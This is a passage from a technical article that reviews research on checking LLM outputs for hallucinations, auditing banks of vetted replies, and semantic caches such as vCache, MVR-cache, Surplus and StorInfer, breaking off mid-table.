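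None of the five ranking methods eliminated hallucinations. The software counted missing and wrong facts but often overlooked added ones, so three annotators read the selected outputs. They found between 14 and 40 hallucinations per method in 360 outputs, or roughly 4% to 11%. Ranking on word overlap alone produced the fewest hallucinations, but only 44% of its outputs were perfect. It is unclear whether word overlap itself reduces hallucination, because the paper's group averages contradict its counts and the difference was not statistically significant.

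Ramirez and colleagues name real-time use as a possible limitation of their method, but this does not apply to a bank of pre-generated replies. Their models are several generations old, so the error rates are of historical interest. Developers today still have to make sure that the score penalises content not in the input and that the input is true.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The simplest automated check samples several versions of a model's reply and compares their answers, so it needs no source document. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 write worked solutions to textbook problems, for use as hints in a tutoring program. Six students checked the solutions and found that 32% had a wrong answer and wrong working. The researchers then used a technique called self-consistency,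 in which they generated ten solutions per problem, grouped those with the same final answer, and kept the answer from the largest group.

| Subject | Wrong with one solution | Wrong with the most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Each subject had only 11 to 24 problems, so a single problem accounts for 4 to 9 percentage points. Pardos and colleagues also gave hints to learners, who improved about as much with ChatGPT's hints as with human tutors' hints. One of the researchers had checked each ChatGPT hint by hand and dropped every problem whose hint failed, so the result applies only to vetted replies.

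Voting among several answers from a model works when its wrong answers differ from one another, but fails when it keeps making the same mistake. A check for agreement would have exposed the three conflicting birthdays in the test by Kalai and colleagues. But suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the software breaks ties at random. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, choosing the more common of ten independent answers cuts the error rate to about 10%. If it is wrong 70% of the time, the same procedure raises the error rate to about 90%. This could easily happen with a deadline that has changed, when many old web pages give the old date and only one new rule book gives the current one.

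Answers are also easier to compare in mathematics than in dialogue, because software can tell whether two final answers are the same number, while free-form replies differ in wording even when they agree. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of comparing samples on answers to factual questions. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One version of SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for disagreement among samples, scored between 0.51 and 0.75 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.48 and 0.70 on answers from Qwen2.5 14B, depending on the set of questions.

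### Comparison with documents

Su and colleagues also tested a method that looks for evidence outside the model. A language model searched Wikipedia using the question and the answer, then judged whether the passages it found supported the answer. This scored between 0.49 and 0.75 on the Llama answers and between 0.51 and 0.81 on the Qwen answers, so it wasn't reliably better than looking inside the model. The two types of method tend to fail on different answers. When a method of one type was wrong, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% when both methods were of the same type. Adding a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words to the Wikipedia check raised its best score from 0.81 to 0.86.

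Much of the difficulty in checking replies is finding the right passage. "Taylor Momsen" is the correct answer to the question of who played Cindy Lou Who in the film *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*, but the checker marked it as a hallucination when one search found nothing about the actress. It accepted the answer when given a passage that named her.

Su and colleagues got far better results from the judge that labelled their test data. This judge was given the correct answer and the evidence along with each reply. People who reviewed its decisions on 1,602 replies agreed with 97.4% of its rejections and 99.0% of its 712 passes. It therefore passed only about seven wrong replies, although more than half of the 1,602 were wrong. A developer who generates candidates from a known rule can come close to these conditions by giving the checker that rule, which isn't possible for an open-ended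 assistant.

Checking claims against a supplied document is harder than comparing two short answers. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets of claims that people have checked against source documents. Qwen3-32B reached an average balanced accuracy of 77.6%, with scores ranging from 60% to 90% across the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

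Partly wrong replies are harder to detect than wholly wrong ones. In *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, Cheung (2025) took more than 100 questions about a retailer's staff handbook and gave each a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. In one example, according to the handbook, the shop is open from nine to five, Sunday to Saturday, and the partly correct answer gives the right hours but says Monday to Friday. Cheung's method splits each answer into sentences, uses two small models to estimate the probability that each sentence is right, and combines the results so that one bad sentence lowers the whole answer's score. Cheung measured success by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. Every method tested had an F1 of at least 0.89 when separating correct answers from wholly wrong ones.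 The best F1 for separating correct answers from partly correct ones was 0.81, with a threshold chosen to suit the test data. Accepting every answer would score 0.67, since half of the answers in that comparison were correct. The bank's wrong deadline is also one of the difficult cases, because the rest of the sentence is accurate.

Checkers do worse when they have no source as definite as a handbook to check replies against. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models on real users' conversations, and the best had an F1 of 0.64 at detecting hallucinations. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on replies from a mental-health chatbot. GPT models missed 90.7% of the hallucinations and had an F1 of 0.17, while a method that drew on human experts' knowledge of the field reached 0.72.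 Another detector, SAC3, was 86% to 90% accurate but caught no hallucinations, because it passed every reply. A developer choosing a checker therefore needs to know what share of false replies it catches, as well as its accuracy.

These tests used models that are smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, so a developer today can probably do better. The calculation that turns a checker's performance into the quality of a response bank stays the same. Let b be the share of candidates that are false, m the share of false candidates that the checker misses, and a the share of true candidates that it accepts. The share of false replies among those that pass is then

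e = bm / (bm + (1 − b)a)

If 8% of candidates are false, and the checker catches 78% of these and accepts 78% of the true ones, then e, the share of accepted candidates that are false, is 2.4%. Adding a second checker with the same abilities and independent mistakes would lower e to 0.7%, but together they would reject about 40% of the true candidates. That is acceptable offline. It is doubtful that the checkers' mistakes would be independent, especially if both are language models that learned from much the same text.

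Generating many candidates can also make vetting less reliable. Suppose all ten candidates for a difficult question are false, and the checker has a 22% chance of passing each. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one false candidate 92% of the time. A developer who keeps sampling until something passes will therefore fill the bank's entries for the hardest questions with false replies that the checker missed. It is safer to drop a question, or send it to a person, when most of its candidates fail.

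### Human reviewers

People usually do the final check, and they can miss most of the errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four.

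The errors listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* include a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

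Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. This is a problem for pre-generation, because the better the model and the automated filter are, the fewer errors a reviewer sees and the easier it becomes to approve everything. In the simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, far more than a reviewer of filtered candidates should see. By the formula above, reviewers who miss two thirds of false candidates and accept every true one would reduce the share of false replies only from 8% to 5.5%.

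Bank replies are easier to check than medical ones in some respects. Two of the four medical errors were failures to recognise an emergency, which a physician could notice only by thinking through the patient's symptoms afresh, whereas a reviewer can check a sentence about a deadline against a written rule. The six students who checked the mathematics hints of Pardos and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, and those hints had definite right answers. It is therefore plausible that reviewers would miss few errors in factual replies, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and one simulation with 20 physicians is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

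Reviewers who work from memory can also misjudge statements. GPT-Neo generated a statement that the country singer Kellie Pickler is also a rapper, and Reed and colleagues counted it as true without citing a source. Reviewers should have the supporting document on screen and mark the passage that shows whether a statement is true.

Review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study by a team there of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work. A physician has to repeat this work for every message, whereas a reply in the bank, once reviewed, can serve thousands of callers. Pardos and colleagues needed about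 38 seconds to review each hint. At that speed, reading all ten candidates for 300 questions takes 31 hours, and reading only the top-ranked one takes about three.

Developers can test their own reviewers by copying the medical study's design. They slip some known errors into the queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anything goes live.

### Auditing a response bank by sampling

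A bank with tens of thousands of entries is too large for careful reading, but a random sample can put a limit on its error rate. If a share e of the entries is false, the probability that n randomly chosen entries contain no false one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A bank with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such an audit with no errors at most about one time in twenty. Finding no errors in 300 entries thus gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. When no errors are found, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 entries. One error in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

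In a study by Ramirez and colleagues, two experts read 100 of ChatGPT's ranked outputs and found no hallucinations or other errors. If those outputs were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same arithmetic.

The bound holds only if every entry had the same chance of selection. An auditor who reads the first 300 entries, or the 300 with the clearest source documents, learns little about the others. Errors tend to cluster in awkward entries, such as those about rarely used products or rules with exceptions, and a convenient sample is likely to leave these out.

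It also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor misses a share m of them, the upper bound becomes about 3/(n(1 − m)). With the physicians' miss rate of two thirds, an audit that finds no errors in 300 entries shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. The auditor should therefore be more careful than the original reviewers, and also independent of them, because someone who works from the same outdated rule book will approve the same outdated replies.

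A random sample of entries also ignores how often callers hear each one. An audit of 300 entries would almost certainly miss a single false reply among 10,000, even if callers heard it often. After launch, the auditor can instead sample 300 random plays from the call log, which would almost certainly include a false reply that answered a tenth of all calls. Before launch, it is sensible to read every entry that developers expect to be popular and sample the rest.

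Small reply banks don't need these methods, because a reviewer who spends 38 seconds on each entry can read a 200-entry bank in about two hours.

### Vetted replies as training data

Some developers use vetted replies to train a smaller model, which then writes its own replies live. Ramirez and colleagues planned to do this with their ranked outputs to get around the time limit. Lewis and White tried it in *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) for the COSI avatar, a virtual museum guide at the Center of Science and Industry in Columbus, Ohio. The existing guide matched each spoken question to one of about 130 prepared questions and read out a scripted answer. It always answered a question in the same words and could not answer questions outside the list.

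Lewis and White had ChatGPT rephrase old conversations with the guide and invent new ones from the museum's documents, which produced 656 conversations for about $60. They then had ChatGPT look for the passage behind each of the guide's statements and, in a further round, judge whether the passage supported it. The researchers deleted or rewrote unsupported lines, often replacing them with an admission that the guide didn't know. In random samples of 100 lines, hallucinations fell from nine before this cleaning to two after it. The researchers used the cleaned conversations to train T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters.

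To compare the new model with ChatGPT, the researchers picked the 100 test questions on which the two models' answers differed most. ChatGPT, given detailed instructions and the right document, said something untrue in 34 answers, while the new model did so in six. When true statements that the document didn't support are also counted, the totals rise to 77 and 12. A version of the new model trained without the last round of data cleaning made untrue statements in 13 answers, which suggests that the cleaning helped. The new model failed to answer the question in 11 cases, compared with three for ChatGPT. Because the questions were not a random sample, these numbers can't be used to estimate how often museum visitors would hear an error. The researchers also assumed that the system always finds the right document.

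The improvement over ChatGPT is large, but the trained model can still make up answers, which the old guide could not. Even when the old guide chose a wrong or outdated script, somebody had approved every sentence visitors heard. The trained model learns patterns from approved sentences and writes new ones that nobody has read. When a tester told it that grenades were fun toys and then asked whether they were, it repeated the claim, which was not in any museum document. Lewis and White did not consider the model ready for real use.

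Auditing the training conversations cannot establish how accurate such a model's answers are. Even if all the conversations were correct, the model could combine two exhibits into one or carry a detail from the visitor's question into its answer. Its answers count as live generation in the overall error calculation, and the museum would have to estimate their error rate from a random sample of what the model tells visitors.

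## Benchmark tests of picking the right stored reply

A vetted reply still misinforms a caller if it answers a different question. A banking study in InfoQ, an online magazine for software developers, gives examples from a system that matched customers' questions to stored ones by similarity. A business owner who wrote "I don't want this business account anymore" got instructions for cancelling automatic payments, at a reported confidence of 84.9%. A customer who no longer wanted a card got instructions for closing an investment account, and one looking for a cash machine got instructions for checking a loan balance.

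Those customers probably noticed the error, but a mismatch is harder to spot when the stored question only lacks a qualifier. The question "How do I buy stocks after hours?" matched the stored question "How do I buy stocks", whose answer is true and on topic but leaves out what changes after the exchange closes. Another customer's question, "Can I skip my loan payment this month", matched "What happens if I miss a loan payment", so the reply described the consequences of missing a payment without saying whether the customer could skip one.

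The developers attribute this error to the embedding averaging over the whole sentence. "After hours" is a small part of the question, so it barely changes the embedding, even though it changes the answer. Reviewers can write the condition into the reply ("During normal trading hours, ...") so that the caller can at least notice that the reply doesn't fit.

### The banking study

The developers took 100 frequently asked questions from bank websites and gave each one ten variations in different styles, making 1,000 test queries. For "how do I cancel a Zelle payment" (Zelle is an American payment service), the variations included "can i take back money i zelled to someone" and "cancel zelle?". Each question also had three distractors, which look similar but need a different answer. One for the Zelle question was "how do I reverse a completed wire transfer", with a similarity of 0.91.

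The developers tested seven embedding models in four configurations. In the first, the store began empty and every model used a similarity threshold of 0.7. If no stored question reached the threshold, a language model answered and the system stored its answer. In the second, each model had its own threshold, between 0.7 and 0.93. In the third, they loaded the 100 original questions and 300 distractors into the store beforehand. The fourth added a filter that kept very short, vague, misspelled and ungrammatical queries from entering the store.

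The first four columns of figures give false hits as a share of all queries.

| Embedding model | Empty store, threshold 0.7 | Own threshold | Preloaded store | Filtered store | Final hit rate | False share of final hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instructor-large | 99.0% | 14.1% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 4.9% |
| bge-m3 | 42.4% | 19.0% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 78.6% | 5.7% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 70.2% | 6.7% |
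| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 40.0% | 16.5% | 8.8% | 5.1% | 77.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 34.2% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 71.1% | 7.5% |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 85.6% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 7.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 99.0% | 27.2% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 60.1% | 15.3% |

The main result is that instructor-large's rate of wrong replies fell from 99% to 3.8%. Both figures are percentages of all queries, including those the store did not answer. In the last configuration, the store answered 776 queries and gave the wrong reply to 38 of them, or 4.9%. This is almost the same as the 5% assumed in the worked example of overall error rates, where the response bank barely improved on live generation.

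The 99% figure is a poor measure of matching. In that run, instructor-large sent only one of the 1,000 queries to the language model, so the store held a single answer, which the system gave to the other 999 queries. That answer was right nine times, presumably for the other nine variations of the same question. Choosing a sensible threshold accounts for 85 of the 95 percentage points of improvement.

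The developers put more weight on the third configuration, in which false hits fell from 14.1% to 5.8% while the hit rate rose from 63.7% to 79.5%. When a store starts empty, the first person to ask a question cannot get the right stored answer, so any hit is false. A response bank starts full, so the preloaded runs are the relevant ones. But they are easier than real use because every test query was a variation of a question in the store. The study does not measure what happens when, for example, a caller asks about removing a payee and the bank has entries only on payments.

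The filter in the last configuration controlled what the system stored. One of the Zelle variations was "I need to stop something I did". If the system stores that sentence with the Zelle answer, the sentence will match requests from anyone who wants to undo anything. A response bank that contains only reviewed questions already has this protection. The scoring also has a weakness, because it counts the Zelle answer as correct for that sentence, although a bank clerk would have asked what the customer had done.

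To get below 3.8%, the developers propose adding a cross-encoder, which processes the new question and a stored one together and could therefore detect that only one mentions "after hours". They also propose fixed rules based on banking knowledge, but give no results for either method.

### An audit of GPTCache

The banking queries were written for a test, but *InstCache* (2024), which proposes a store that accepts only exact matches, used messages from real users. Zou, Liu and colleagues ran GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on English messages from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They then asked another language model, DeepSeek V3, whether each message and its stored match would have similar answers.

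With a threshold of 0.9, GPTCache answered 22.0% of messages from the store, and DeepSeek V3 judged 29.9% of those hits to be mismatches. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the hit rate to 17.7% but increased the share of mismatches to 33.6%. Most of the lost hits were good ones, which fell from 15.4 to 11.7 per 100 messages, while mismatches fell from 6.6 to 5.9.

Some of the mismatches are plain errors, such as a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness that matched one about Hugh Everett's. Others are debatable. A question about writing a blog post matched a request for help setting up a blog, and one answer might have served both. The judge was also lenient in accepting "what's the day today?" and "what day is it today?" as a match. The questions mean the same thing, but an answer stored yesterday would be false today.

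Zou and colleagues used a small embedding model and did not report any human check of the judge's decisions. People also ask ChatGPT about far more subjects than they ask a bank about. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a helpline, but it is good evidence that a high similarity threshold alone does not keep false hits rare.

### vCache: a separate curve for each entry

A single similarity threshold works badly because the nearest wrong question is closer to some entries than to others. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 45,000 prompts. Right and wrong matches had almost the same average similarity, 0.84 for one group and 0.85 for the other, so the score hardly separated them. The best threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.0 across entries.

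Their system, vCache, learns a separate curve for each entry while it is in use. The operator sets only a maximum error rate, δ. When a question arrives, vCache finds the most similar stored question and the similarity s between them. It then consults that entry's history, a list of earlier questions that came closest to the same entry, with their similarities and a record of whether the stored reply would have been right. To this history it fits an S-shaped curve:

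P(right | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which the stored reply is right half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. An entry about cancelling a payment needs a high t if customers often ask about cancelling a payee, while an entry about opening hours may need only a low t.

A curve fitted to a few observations is unreliable, so vCache uses a pessimistic estimate, α, of the probability that the stored reply is right. It then chooses at random between the stored reply and the live model. The probability of calling the live model is

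τ = 1 − δ/(1 − α)

or zero if this is negative. The user gets a wrong stored reply with probability (1 − τ)(1 − α), which equals δ. With δ at 1% and α at 98%, vCache plays the stored reply half the time, and 2% of those replies are wrong, which makes 1% overall. If α is only 90%, it plays the stored reply one time in ten. If α is 99% or more, it always does.

Whenever vCache calls the live model, it sends the user the live reply, compares that reply with the stored one, and records the result in the stored entry's history. If the two replies differ, vCache adds the new question and its reply as a new entry. It uses string comparison for one-word answers and a language model for longer ones.

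Schroeder and colleagues prove that the error rate stays within δ if questions are independent draws from an unchanging mix and the true relationship between similarity and correctness follows the S-shaped curve. The limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those that go to the live model, so the error rate among stored replies is higher. In one run with δ at 2%, vCache answered 35.5% of prompts from the store. Wrong stored replies made up 1.2% of answers to all prompts and 3.4% of answers from the store.

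### What the vCache benchmarks test

Schroeder and colleagues built four benchmarks. The first starts with 3,500 prompts that people typed into LM-Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. GPT-4.1-nano wrote paraphrases to bring the total to 60,000, and a stored reply counts as correct if its prompt and the new prompt come from the same original. The second has 45,000 classification tasks with one-word answers. The third has 150,000 real web searches, which GPT-4.1-nano sorted into groups that should get the same response. The fourth mixes classification tasks with 3,500 prompts for which the store never has a right answer.

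On the chat prompts, vCache made far fewer errors than a fixed threshold at a similar hit rate.

| Method | Setting | Wrong, share of all prompts | Hit rate | Wrong, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% | 6.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 0.97 | 5.2% | 67% | 7.8% |
| One learned threshold for all entries | δ = 5% | 4.3% | 45% | 9.6% |
| vCache | δ = 2% | 0.5% | 41% | 1.2% |
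| vCache | δ = 5% | 2.0% | 54% | 3.7% |
| Separate curves without the pessimistic estimate | none | 2.1% | 68% | 3.1% |

The last row shows that the guarantee lowers the hit rate. Separate curves without the pessimistic estimate had about the same error rate as vCache at δ = 5% and a hit rate 14 percentage points higher, but the operator could not set a limit on the error rate in advance.

Fixed thresholds also got worse as the store filled up, because every new entry is another possible wrong match. On the web searches, even a threshold of 0.99 had an error rate of 1.7% by the end. A response bank that grows from 200 entries to 2,000 could have the same problem, so its developers should retest the threshold after each large addition.

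These benchmarks only partly resemble a helpline. One classification task is to judge whether a product review is friendly. Two reviews of unrelated films can both be friendly, so the system can match them for a bad reason and still be scored as correct. The chat benchmark assumes that every paraphrase by GPT-4.1-nano kept the meaning of the original. None of the four benchmarks includes trick questions like the wire-transfer question in the banking study.

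### Two successors

The first successor, *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026), measures similarity differently, splitting each prompt into segments and embedding each segment separately. It scores each segment of the new prompt by its similarity to the closest segment of the stored prompt and averages these scores. It then does the same for each segment of the stored prompt and averages the two results.

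Suppose a caller says "I'm abroad, how do I cancel a payment?" and the stored question is "How do I cancel a payment?" With invented scores, the stored question matches the caller's second segment perfectly, scoring 1.0. In the other direction, the best match for "I'm abroad" scores 0.2 and the second segment scores 1.0, for an average of 0.6. The combined similarity is 0.8, so "I'm abroad" affects the score much more than it might with a single embedding.

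A small neural network, trained on 3,000 labelled prompts per dataset, chooses where to split the prompt from places such as punctuation marks. vCache's rule then decides whether to use the stored reply. "How do I buy stocks after hours?" has no punctuation before the end, so a system that splits only at punctuation would treat it as one segment and could still lose the qualifier "after hours".

Noshad and colleagues report up to 37% more hits than the best earlier methods at the same error limit, in a test on web searches where the system stored every prompt it received. Cui, Ma and Tang later ran the MVR-cache code on web searches with a 1% error limit and found a smaller gain, with a hit rate of 3.17% compared with 3.01% for vCache.

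The same three researchers built the second successor, Surplus, which keeps the ordinary similarity score but changes the rule for deciding when to use a stored reply. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache never used an entry with fewer than four recorded comparisons, and that 33% to 64% of its decisions involved such an entry. As a result, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors the operator had allowed and sent the live model many questions it could have answered from the store.

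Surplus lets paraphrases of the same question share their history, so a new wording can draw on the record of earlier ones. It estimates the risk that each match is wrong and sorts the estimates into 48 bands. It uses stored replies from the safest band first, then adds riskier bands until the expected errors approach the limit. As an audit, it sends a random fifth of the questions in those bands to the live model. The other four fifths get stored replies, so each wrong match found in the audit represents about four that users received. If the estimated errors exceed the allowance, Surplus stops using stored replies from the riskier bands.

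Cui and colleagues tested five streams of prompts with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations and, on the three randomly ordered streams, served 40% more hits than vCache. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 combinations. It failed on a stream sorted by type of task, where its worst run had 1.43 times the permitted errors. Sorting breaks the assumption that the mix of prompts stays the same, as a price change does when hundreds of customers ring about it on the same morning. A threshold calibrated once, on the first tenth of the same stream, did much worse, ending with an error rate of 11.4% to 12.5% under a 1% limit. Developers who tune a threshold before launch and never adjust it take a similar risk.

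The hit rate possible under an error limit also depends heavily on who decides what counts as an error. On chat prompts with a 1% limit, Surplus had a hit rate of 25.5% under the benchmark's own labels. When the language model Qwen3-8B compared the actual answers, the hit rate fell to between 8.5% and 8.8%. With the larger Qwen3.8-27B as judge, it was 4.8% on the one ordering of the prompts that Cui and colleagues tried. Surplus kept errors within 1% each time, by the standard used in that test. On web searches, human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark labels.

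### Matching the model and matching the truth

The main objection to vCache and its successors is their standard for a correct reply. All three treat a stored reply as correct if it agrees with what the live model would have written, and Schroeder and colleagues define the live model's output as the "true response". That standard makes sense for saving money without changing the service, but a response bank exists because the live model is sometimes wrong.

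Suppose the live model's replies give the cancellation deadline as midnight on the day of payment, which is one day too late. If the stored reply is an earlier live answer with the same mistake, the two agree and vCache records a correct hit. If a reviewer has put the right deadline in the stored reply, the two disagree and vCache records an error. vCache then uses the vetted reply less often and calls the live model more often in the cases where vetting is most useful.

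This also limits how much such a system can reduce hallucination. If its replies differ in substance from the live model's on at most a share δ of questions, its factual error rate can differ from the live model's by at most δ. For example, if the live model is wrong 8% of the time and δ is 1%, the system's error rate must be between 7% and 9%. A larger δ allows a larger improvement, but also a larger deterioration.

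Zhou and colleagues built a vCache-style cache and tested it with weak live models on their knowledge-base questions, which require several steps of reasoning. The five language models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, answered only 8% to 38% of questions correctly when working live. With limits between 1% and 5%, the cache answered 6% to 26% of questions from the store, and 62% to 92% of those hits were wrong against the reference answers, similar to the live models' own error rates. With Qwen3-8B and a 2% limit, the cache reproduced the model's answers, including its mistakes, so overall accuracy was almost the same with the cache (37.7%) as without it (37.9%).

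Zhou and colleagues caution that this was not a faithful replication, because they worked from the published algorithms and used a 384-number embedding. They say a faithful version would need a 1,024-number embedding and the original code to confirm how vCache allows for uncertainty. The test was also unfavourable because it used small models on hard questions, so a bank with a strong live model should expect well under 62% of its hits to be wrong. The argument about agreement and truth doesn't depend on these percentages, since it follows from vCache's definition of a correct reply.

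The obvious remedy is to keep the separate curves but have a reviewer, or a checker with the bank's rules, decide whether the stored reply answers the new question. δ would then limit how often callers get a stored reply that doesn't answer their question, though the fallback's errors would add to these. Zhou and colleagues tried part of this by judging stored replies against reference answers, which were available for a sample of queries. The cache then answered only 3% of questions from the store. It still stored unchecked live answers. Zhou and colleagues describe a semantic cache of verified answers, the design closest to a response bank, as untested.

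A bank of stored replies would need many more human judgements than vCache does, because vCache gets its comparisons from the live model. If each entry needs at least four judgements, a bank of 300 entries needs at least 1,200 before every entry is in use. Developers could write and label confusing questions before launch, as in the banking study, but vCache's guarantee assumes that questions arrive in the proportions that real callers ask them.

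These systems also gather evidence in a way that doesn't suit a response bank well. The audit in Surplus gives a live reply to a fifth of the users who could have had a stored one. On a helpline that falls back on live generation, those callers would hear unvetted text so that the system could learn. It seems better to play the vetted reply and have someone check a sample of calls afterwards.

### Follow-up questions and misheard words

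Schroeder and colleagues describe semantic caches as effective for single-turn interactions, in which each message makes sense by itself. But telephone callers often refer to something said earlier. If a caller asks "Can I still cancel it?", the text and its embedding are the same whether "it" is a payment, a card or an appointment. No threshold or learned curve can therefore separate these cases.

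One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the turn as a complete question, such as "Can I still cancel my payment to my landlord?", before matching. The caller still hears only vetted sentences, but the rewriting takes time and the model may mistake what "it" refers to. Another remedy is to embed the last few turns together, but the embedding may then match stored questions less closely, because they have no conversation before them.

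The benchmarks barely test queries that depend on earlier turns. Every banking query is meant to stand alone, even "I need to stop something I did". Noshad and colleagues criticise two of the vCache datasets for leaving out multi-turn conversations and add two of their own, but these contain reworded question-answering prompts. They test whether matching still works when a prompt is rephrased, and no pronoun in them refers to an earlier turn of a call. Cui and colleagues mention ContextCache, a system for multi-turn queries, but do not include it in their comparison.

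None of these benchmarks uses speech either. The nearest substitute is the banking study's misspelled and ungrammatical variations, such as "How do I cancle a Zele paymet?", but its tables combine all ten styles, so they don't show how much the spelling mattered. Typing errors also differ from recognition errors, because a speech recogniser usually outputs real words rather than visible misspellings. If it transcribes "payee" as "payment", the transcript is a well-formed question that the caller did not ask, and it may match a stored question with a similarity of 1, which even the strictest threshold would accept.

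To measure how speech-recognition errors affect the choice of reply, a developer can run the matcher twice on each recorded call, once on a careful human transcript and once on the recogniser's output, and count how often the chosen reply changes.

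## Measurements of coverage, response time and computing cost

People rarely send a chatbot a message that someone else has already sent word for word. Zou and colleagues counted repeats among the opening messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations they used to audit GPTCache. They removed messages such as "hello" that drew very short replies, and duplicates from the same IP address. Only 3.7% of the remaining messages were repeats. The most common message appeared 3,551 times and the second most common 155 times. Web searches repeat far more often because they usually have fewer than five words.

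Counting similar messages gives a much higher figure. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) stored half of the WildChat messages and compared the other half with them. About 40% had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a stored message. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million chatbot conversations, 68% did. These figures include identical messages, which Zou and colleagues had mostly removed.

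Two similar messages may still need different answers. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, set a loose similarity threshold of 0.55 and got hit rates of 51% to 60% on LMSYS messages and Quora questions. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a complete answer to the stored question would also completely answer the new one. It accepted only 2% to 4% of the sampled hits, so between 1.1% and 2.2% of messages had a suitable stored answer. Even among the closest tenth of the LMSYS pairs, it accepted only 9%. Many of those messages shared a long template and differed only in the text pasted into it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge was a small model and no human checked its judgments, but the gap between the hit rate and the share of suitable answers is too large for the judge's errors alone to explain.

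Requests repeat more often in services with a narrow purpose. *Speech Understanding on Tiny Devices with A Learning Cache* cites research on home assistants in which 77% of sessions (2023) involved only one or two subjects, such as the weather or a schedule.

 

*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) tested the reuse of stored results for database analysis requests. When a language model reduced each request to a key representing its meaning, the system could reuse a stored result for 82% of requests, compared with 28% when it matched their text. These controlled tests produced no false hits. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), none of 500 prompts to a single agent system repeated another exactly, but 38.7% had a match at a threshold of 0.90. That figure counts all matches, whether or not the stored output was right.

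A telephone helpline probably lies somewhere between open-ended chat and a database. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives hit rates of 10% to 15% for customer support, 12% for general chat and 55% for writing code, but doesn't explain how they were measured. A bank would do better to examine its own calls. Someone has to read a sample of the misses, because a running system's log doesn't show whether no suitable reply was stored or the threshold was too strict.

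### StorInfer: predicting questions from documents

A developer without call records can have a language model predict questions from the company's documents. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes StorInfer, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes questions that a user might ask about it. To limit repetition, StorInfer includes as many recent questions in the prompt as will fit and discards any new question whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.99. As repeats become more frequent, it also makes the model's word choice more random by raising a setting called temperature in steps of 0.1, from 0.7 to at most 1.0.

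The model then answers each question, and StorInfer stores the pair. Developers can use a stronger model for this step than would be practical to run live, although Park and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to prepare answers and to reply live. They took 200 documents from each of three public question sets and stored 150,000 pairs.

When a user asks a question, StorInfer searches the store and starts the live model at the same time. The search runs on the main processor and disk while the model runs on the graphics processor, so they don't need the same hardware. If the search finds a stored question whose similarity to the user's is at least 0.9, StorInfer returns the stored answer and stops the model. Otherwise the model finishes its reply, and the failed search adds no delay.

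| Question set | Hit rate without variety measures | Hit rate with them | Average latency with them | Reduction from live generation |
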